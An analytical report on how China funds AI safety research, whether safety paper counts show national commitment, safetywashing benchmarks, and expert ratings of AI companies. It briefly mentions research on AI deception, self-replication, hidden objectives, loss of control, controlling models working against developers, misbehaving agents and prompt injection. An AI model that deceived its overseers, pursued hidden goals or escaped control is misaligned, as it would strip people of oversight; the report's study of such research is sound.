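NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) does not include trustworthy and safe AI among its subjects, which range from theorem proving to virtual cells and rare diseases. The topic is also missing from NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026), which includes fusion reactors and aircraft engines. The planned budget fell by about half between those two years. The University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) also describes a focus on AI for science and fairly modest grants.

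Words that suggest safety research often mean something else in these calls. In the 2025 guide, "explainable" methods are for analysing chemical reactions, "robustness" is a property of the grids used in physical simulations, and "credible" simulations are realistic ones. In the 2026 guide, "safe decision-making" belongs to a project on robots that predict how the physical world will behave. One of its targets is for predictions to break physical rules, such as the conservation of energy, no more than 5% of the time. NSFC used similar language in *2020年度国家自然科学基金指南引导类原创探索* (2020), which called for robust and trustworthy models and listed the cleaner use of coal and oil as a possible application. Counting grants by keywords in their titles would therefore overstate safety funding.

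### The special call of late 2024

NSFC invited more direct work on safety in a special call, *数据科学与人工智能前沿探索* (roughly, "data science and frontier exploration in AI") (2024). NSFC planned to award 10 to 15 two-year grants across 12 research directions, three of them under "AI governance and safety".

One of the three was trustworthy testing of AI agents, including attacks on them and the risks of several agents working together. Another was "intrinsically safe and controllable" models, which covered weaknesses inside a model and ways to detect abnormal behaviour, but also watermarks to protect the owner's copyright. The last combined detecting AI-generated content with red-teaming, fairness and aligning models with values and ethics.

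Of these topics, detecting abnormal behaviour is the closest to loss of control, which NSFC does not mention in this call or in its 2025 and 2026 guides. If NSFC divided the money equally among the 12 directions, the three on safety received 8.75 million yuan (about $1.2 million), enough for three or four grants.

The special call may also explain why safety disappeared from the major plan. NSFC may have moved the topic to the special call, since applications for it opened less than two months before NSFC published the plan's 2025 guide. But the special grants end in December 2026, and the plan's 2026 guide still omits safety.

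### The ministry's larger programme

The ministry planned to spend 534 million yuan on 21 tasks listed in *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2021年度项目申报指南* (2021). For most tasks outside basic theory, applicants had to raise at least two yuan from other sources for every yuan from the state. This rule favours research with commercial uses, because companies have more reason to invest in a product than in a study of deceptive models.

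The following year's call, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南* (2022), had 16 tasks and set aside 40 million yuan for up to eight projects led by young scientists. One task was about trustworthy AI, but it was for research on legislation. The ministry had come closer to technical safety in an earlier draft, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南建议* (2022). The draft included a broad task on basic theory, which also covered chips, and listed "safe and trustworthy" AI as one of its several goals.

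Outsiders know less about current spending. The ministry restricted the 2022 guide to registered users, although a copy appeared on a university website. A national programme with almost the same name opened a new round in June 2026, and applicants must log in to see the full guide, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"* (2026). Each project can have five sub-projects and involve ten institutions, so a project with an unrelated title could include a safety study.

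### City laboratories

Local governments also pay for safety research. Shanghai set up a laboratory for AI safety and governance in July 2024, and Beijing followed in September, according to Concordia AI's review of that year. The review gives no budget for either, and by January 2025 there had been no further news of the Shanghai laboratory's work. The announcements therefore suggest political interest, but they do not show how much research the cities paid for.

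Shanghai AI Laboratory, a separate and much larger institution, has had a clearer effect through its many papers. A laboratory with its own budget can study self-replication without waiting for a national call for proposals on the subject.

### What acknowledgements can show

Researchers usually list their funders and grant numbers at the end of a paper. An analyst can use a grant number to find the funding programme and project title, then compare them with the paper's topic. With enough papers, this comparison could show whether researchers with grants for explainable AI write more about interpretability than their colleagues do.

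The method works poorly when authors list several general grants. Suppose 100 papers on jailbreaks each list three grants, and a grant for trustworthy AI appears on 40 of them. If every grant gets full credit, 40 papers are attributed to trustworthy AI funding. If the credit is divided equally, the total is about 13. Neither figure measures how many of the papers would exist without that grant. Some authors may have done the work with money for computer vision and listed the trustworthy AI grant because they needed results to report to its funder.

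Looking at the same authors' other papers would help show whether the trustworthy AI grant steered them towards jailbreaks. If the grant also appears on 40% of their papers about unrelated subjects, it probably did not. A stronger test would compare researchers who narrowly won such a grant with those who narrowly missed it, but that requires the funder's records of rejected applications.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the grants behind Chinese safety papers. The 2026 conference tracker already includes a search of acknowledgements for other funders, and adding NSFC and ministry grants to that search would take fairly little extra work.

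### Philanthropy in the West

Open Philanthropy, an American organisation now called Coefficient Giving, is credited in far more of the tracker's safety papers than any other philanthropic funder. It appears in 120, compared with ten for the Long-Term Future Fund and eight for the Future of Life Institute. Those 120 are only about 5% of the safety papers searched from the three conferences.

Philanthropy matters more to independent organisations. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes a $36 million grant supporting Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated misbehaving OpenAI agents. That is about 260 million yuan, more than twice the combined planned budgets of NSFC's special call and its 2025 and 2026 major-plan calls. The comparison exaggerates the difference in research capacity, because NSFC's figures cover only direct costs and Chinese universities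 usually pay their professors' salaries separately.

China has no obvious equivalent. The writer Nick Corvino argued in October 2026 that independent safety researchers there have "basically no money", according to EconoTimes. NSFC's rules exclude people without an employer, and postdoctoral researchers and graduate students can't apply to lead projects under the major plan or the special call. Foreign charities must either register an office in China or run temporary projects through a Chinese partner and send the money to the partner's bank account.

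Chinese donors gave an estimated 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023, about a tenth of the donations in the survey that EconoTimes cites. The survey has no separate figure for AI safety, but if 0.1% of the research donations went to it, that would be 14.6 million yuan, more than the estimated safety portion of NSFC's special call.

These differences affect who can choose a research topic. An American researcher with an unusual idea can ask a foundation to fund a new organisation, while a Chinese researcher usually needs a senior post at an established institution, or a supervisor who has one. This could slow the growth of unfashionable topics in China even if total funding were the same in both countries.

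### Proposals for a minimum share

Concordia AI reported in spring 2024 that Chinese experts were discussing minimum funding levels for safety research. In the best-known proposal, *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), an international group including Bengio, Hinton, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

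Later commitments were less specific. In a September 2024 statement from Venice, scientists from China and other countries called for global funding of safety research. That December, 17 Chinese companies promised to advance "frontier safety and security research", but Concordia AI found it unclear how they would do so.

NSFC's published calls suggest that safety's share is much lower than a third. The special call and the 2025 major plan together had a budget of 83 to 95 million yuan. If safety received 8.75 million of this, its share was about 10%. This rough figure covers only two calls and can't be used as a national estimate, because it leaves out the ministry's programme, ordinary NSFC grants and all company spending.

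The effect of a minimum share would also depend on the definition of safety. A company could meet a one-third target by hiring people to filter political content, without studying deception or loss of control. A useful rule would therefore need to specify which risks count as well as the percentage.

### How far funding explains the choice of topics

In its calls, NSFC asks for work on robustness, attacks and value alignment, and Chinese researchers publish a lot on all three. But Chinese research on attacks was already well established in 2019, before NSFC named adversarial examples as a problem in the major plan's 2022 call, so NSFC was at least partly responding to an existing field.

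Explainability is a better test of whether state funding directs research, because NSFC put it in the title of a major plan. If such plans strongly determined what people study, research on the internals of large models should have been common by 2024, but Concordia AI found little of it that spring. NSFC's funding may have done more for the mathematical theory of deep learning, which fits the plan's aims more closely.

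The dedicated safety grants also cannot explain the growth in papers before 2025, because both the 2024 small grants and the special grants began in January 2025. By then, the monthly number of papers on Concordia AI's list had already more than doubled. Even if three special grants each produced 20 papers in two years, those 60 papers would make up only about 7% of the list's growth at its 2025 rate.

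Research on self-replication and deception grew even though the NSFC calls from late 2024 to 2026 did not mention loss of control. General funding for universities and laboratories probably made much of this work possible, while researchers chose the topics themselves. State funding therefore seems to explain how much safety research China can do, and where, better than it explains which risks researchers study. This assessment could change if the restricted guides to the ministry's programme include large safety projects.

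## Whether paper counts show a country's commitment to AI safety

Some writers treat the number of safety papers a country publishes, or their share of its AI research, as a sign of how committed it is to preventing harm compared with other countries. These measures would show commitment only if researchers chose the topic out of concern, their papers described work that makes AI safer, and the people who build and regulate AI used the results.

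### Who draws the inference

Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, argues in a 2025 Time op-ed that China takes AI safety seriously. His evidence includes the number of Chinese papers on frontier safety, which had more than doubled in a year. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) also lists research papers among the signs of growing concern, along with public statements and government documents. The newsletter Import AI drew on a single paper, Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk assessment of leading models, to conclude that China cares about the same risks as the West.

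Tse was answering a common American argument that China doesn't care about AI safety, so the United States can't risk slowing down. According to *Nathan Goes to China*, a 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast that also tries to rebut this argument, the argument ends about half of all American debates on AI policy. Low paper counts are weak evidence that China doesn't care. In ETO's figures, safety makes up 1.5% of Chinese AI research and 4.5% of American, but if such figures measured commitment, Stanford HAI's conference figures would mean that American commitment halved in 2025, which is implausible.

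How much a high count should change anyone's mind depends on how often uncommitted countries have one too. Suppose a committed country has a 90% chance of a boom in safety papers. An uncommitted one has a 60% chance, because its researchers need publications and its companies need polite chatbots. Someone who thought commitment was 50% likely should then raise that to only 60%:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

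If a country is initially judged 50% likely to be committed to AI safety, observing a sign that has a 60% chance of appearing in a committed country and a 10% chance in an uncommitted one would raise that estimate to 86%.

### Why academics write safety papers

University researchers, who write most of China's safety papers, choose topics partly to win grants and promotion, and some may also want recognition abroad. The blog post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that some Chinese experts write about safety to join a global class of farsighted thinkers, especially if their interest is recent and shallow. Its author doubts that they write about safety to deceive foreigners.

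Academic papers could still be a better guide to future policy in China than in the United States. According to Sheehan, Chinese academics fill government advisory bodies and help develop policy, while technology executives often dominate the American debate. He describes how concern about frontier AI spread among leading Chinese scientists from about 2020 and later appeared in policy documents.

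Official statements do not always reflect the experts' concern. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a World Internet Conference report that proposed emergency procedures for halting the deployment of dangerous models. The conference has close ties to China's internet regulator, but the official summaries of its opening and plenary sessions did not address AI safety. Xi Jinping did speak about AI safety in July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that he could have written Xi's remarks himself.

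### Safetywashing

A paper can report a better safety score when the model has only become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) define the term as presenting general capability gains as safety progress, and they tested how easily common benchmarks allow it.

They first gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of skills such as mathematics and reasoning. The score is the weighted combination of test results on which the models differ most, and it captured about 71% of the variation between them. They then checked whether the models with the highest capability scores also did best on each safety benchmark. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which for rankings without ties is

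ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the same order on both measures except that the last two swap places, the sum of d² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, or 90%. If the order is completely reversed, ρ is −100%.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
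| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks correlated highly with model capability, so a company could raise them just by training a larger model. On the benchmarks with negative correlations, more capable models tended to do worse.

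Ren and colleagues give three reasons for safetywashing: companies want to look responsible, researchers want to appeal to funders, and people tend to label anything by a well-known safety team as safety research. All three can raise the number of papers counted as safety research without making any model safer.

The results are fairly favorable to China's focus on deliberate attacks. Jailbreak benchmarks had correlations with general capability between −28% and −43%, and a standard attack on image classifiers had −42%, so papers that use them mostly study something other than general capability. Classifying naturally difficult photographs had a correlation of 98%, so research on that kind of robustness is much harder to distinguish from ordinary computer vision. Papers on training chatbots to give the answers people prefer are also vulnerable to safetywashing, in both countries. Nobody seems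 to have measured which country's papers rely more on benchmarks that closely track general capability.

A paper can be useful even if its benchmark correlates highly with capability. A training method that makes the same model more truthful is real progress, even if larger models are also more truthful. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences between scores. If the best model scores 71 and the worst 70, the order can match capability perfectly even though a larger model would gain almost nothing. A low correlation shows only that a benchmark measures something other than capability, which may not matter for safety.

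Later work suggests better benchmarks are possible. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a study of how models behave under pressure, cites MASK, a newer honesty test on which scores do not rise with general capability. But researchers don't necessarily choose the best benchmarks. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined 31 benchmarks for jailbreaks, false statements and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Benchmarks with prominent authors and working code were more widely used, but those with better-quality code were not. Only 39% of the code repositories ran without changes.

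### What companies publish and what they do

Companies publish some of their safety work and withhold the rest for their own reasons. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published between January 2022 and July 2024. It includes papers that appeared on a company's website or whose first author worked there.

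Thirty-one of the papers were about improving human feedback, the approach behind RLHF, and 19 were about interpretability. Ten dealt with robustness and nine with safety evaluations. Only one was about deliberately building models that misbehave in order to study them. None was specifically about the safety of several AI systems interacting, or about controlling a model that might be working against its developer.

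Delaney and colleagues explain how research can help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its products more useful. Better human feedback, for example, improves both a company's reputation and its products. Companies also have reasons to keep results private. A technique that makes models safer may also make them more capable, which would help competitors, and a paper on a defence against attacks could show attackers how to get around it. Interpretability research is less risky to publish. The large number of papers on human feedback and interpretability therefore partly reflects what is profitable to study and safe to publish.

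Together, the three companies published fewer than three such papers a month, well below the monthly averages for all of China on Concordia AI's list. The two collections use different definitions, but these three companies have the highest safety ratings in the industry, so the contrast shows that the number of papers is a poor measure of a developer's safety practice.

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little incentive to do more work on models built to misbehave. Anthropic nevertheless published an experiment in 2025 on a model trained to have a hidden objective. Their review deliberately left out the values of employees and managers, which could explain such exceptions.

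Companies can also publish good research while weakening their promises to act on it, and a count of their papers would not show this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic leads the industry partly because of its technical research. In 2023 the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In 2026 it replaced this with a weaker promise that depends on what competitors do. Google DeepMind first wrote in its framework that it "would" put development on hold, then that it might, and then made no such commitment. OpenAI and Meta weakened similar promises.

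### How independent experts rate the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked seven experts to grade nine developers. The experts used 37 indicators and evidence up to early June 2026. Scores run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The earlier scores come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Grade for risk assessment, 2026 | Own published safety framework |
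|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | yes |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D− | yes |
| Z.ai (China) | 1.12 | 0.88 | F | no |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | no |
| DeepSeek (China) | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | no |
| Mistral (France) | not rated | 0.33 | F | no |

The average rating for the three Chinese companies fell from 1.04 to 0.74 while the number of Chinese papers on frontier safety grew quickly. The institute also changed the index, adding two indicators and one expert, which may explain part of the fall. But the ratings provide no evidence that the growth in papers changed how these companies work.

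The risk assessment grade covers tests for dangerous abilities and checks by outsiders. The reviewers found little or nothing to assess from the Chinese companies. The leading American companies documented their tests, but almost none had a truly independent review of them.

Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 that called on developers to write safety frameworks, but two years later it had not published one. The LessWrong post *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that adopting Western-style safety policies would make China's calls for international cooperation more credible. But a framework alone is weak evidence of commitment to safety. xAI has one, yet the reviewers found no sign that it had a meaningful safety team, while they gave Z.ai and Alibaba some credit for their safety teams.

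Chinese companies do better on measured behaviour. For current harms, a category that includes safety benchmarks, Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C−, ahead of Meta and xAI. Some of those benchmarks may partly reflect general capability, as Ren and colleagues warn.

The index is an imperfect check on paper counts. It relies mostly on public information, so a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing about it gets a poor grade. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey. One of the 37 indicators is published safety research, so the ratings partly depend on papers. The index also predates the assessment that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI in November 2026.

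Companies within one country also differ more than the two countries do. Anthropic and xAI are about two points apart, twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages.

### Regulation and government testing

China looks stronger on regulation. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) describes frontier safety research as well established in the United States and newer in China, but calls China's AI rules the most extensive in the world. Chinese developers must register and test their models. Tse reports that regulators removed more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules.

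Much of this testing has little to do with catastrophic risk. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined sample test questions marketed as a supplement to a national standard. The questions check, for example, whether a model treats the promotion of human rights as a possible threat to state power. After talks in Shanghai in July 2026, Graylin reported that regulators still focused mainly on controlling information and that leading Chinese developers generally treated safety as a matter of compliance.

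Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, government guidance from China's most influential AI standards body, as a comprehensive account of how Chinese experts understand AI risks. The framework calls for preventing any loss of control that could threaten humanity's survival, but it is not binding.

American companies also respond to legal pressure. The Future of Life Institute notes that several expanded their frameworks as deadlines under American and European rules approached. If compliance makes Chinese safety work a less convincing sign of commitment, the same applies to these frameworks.

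Some Chinese developers told Graylin that American chip restrictions leave them with less computing power for safety tests. That could explain why they run fewer tests, but not why they haven't published a framework, since writing one doesn't require chips.

The countries' testing bodies differ too. As of June 2025, the American and British institutes tested advanced models themselves, including for biological and cyber dangers. Singer and colleagues found that China's counterpart mainly represented the country abroad and left testing to its members. One member, Shanghai AI Laboratory, has the skills to do this testing, but Triolo found little public evidence that it can legally demand access to other developers' models before release. It also develops its own models, which makes it a less independent judge of its competitors.

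The US government has intervened directly at least once. In June 2026, days after Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered its suspension. The department cited national security, so the order is ambiguous evidence of concern about AI safety in general.

### What counts can contribute

Paper counts are most useful as evidence of expertise. A government that decides to test models for deception needs people who know how to do it, and their papers show who they are and what they have tried. Sheehan thinks talks between the United States and China should build each side's confidence that the other understands the risks, because neither can simply trust the other's intentions. Published research can also build some of that confidence.

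Anyone can also inspect the papers and repeat the count each year, whereas outsiders usually learn about a company's internal tests only if the company describes them. If Chinese policy often follows the concerns of leading scientists, a rise in papers on loss of control could be an early sign of new rules.

A claim about a country's commitment also needs evidence of actions that require sacrifice. The claim would be convincing if papers on problems with little commercial reward, such as deception, increased over several years while leading companies published tests for dangerous abilities and let outsiders check them. Companies would also have to delay or restrict some releases because of the results, and a public body would need the legal power and staff to test for the same dangers. Companies in the United States currently do more of this testing, while China has a more developed system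 of mandatory assessment. Requiring tests for loss of control in that assessment would be much stronger evidence of Chinese commitment than another doubling of the number of papers.
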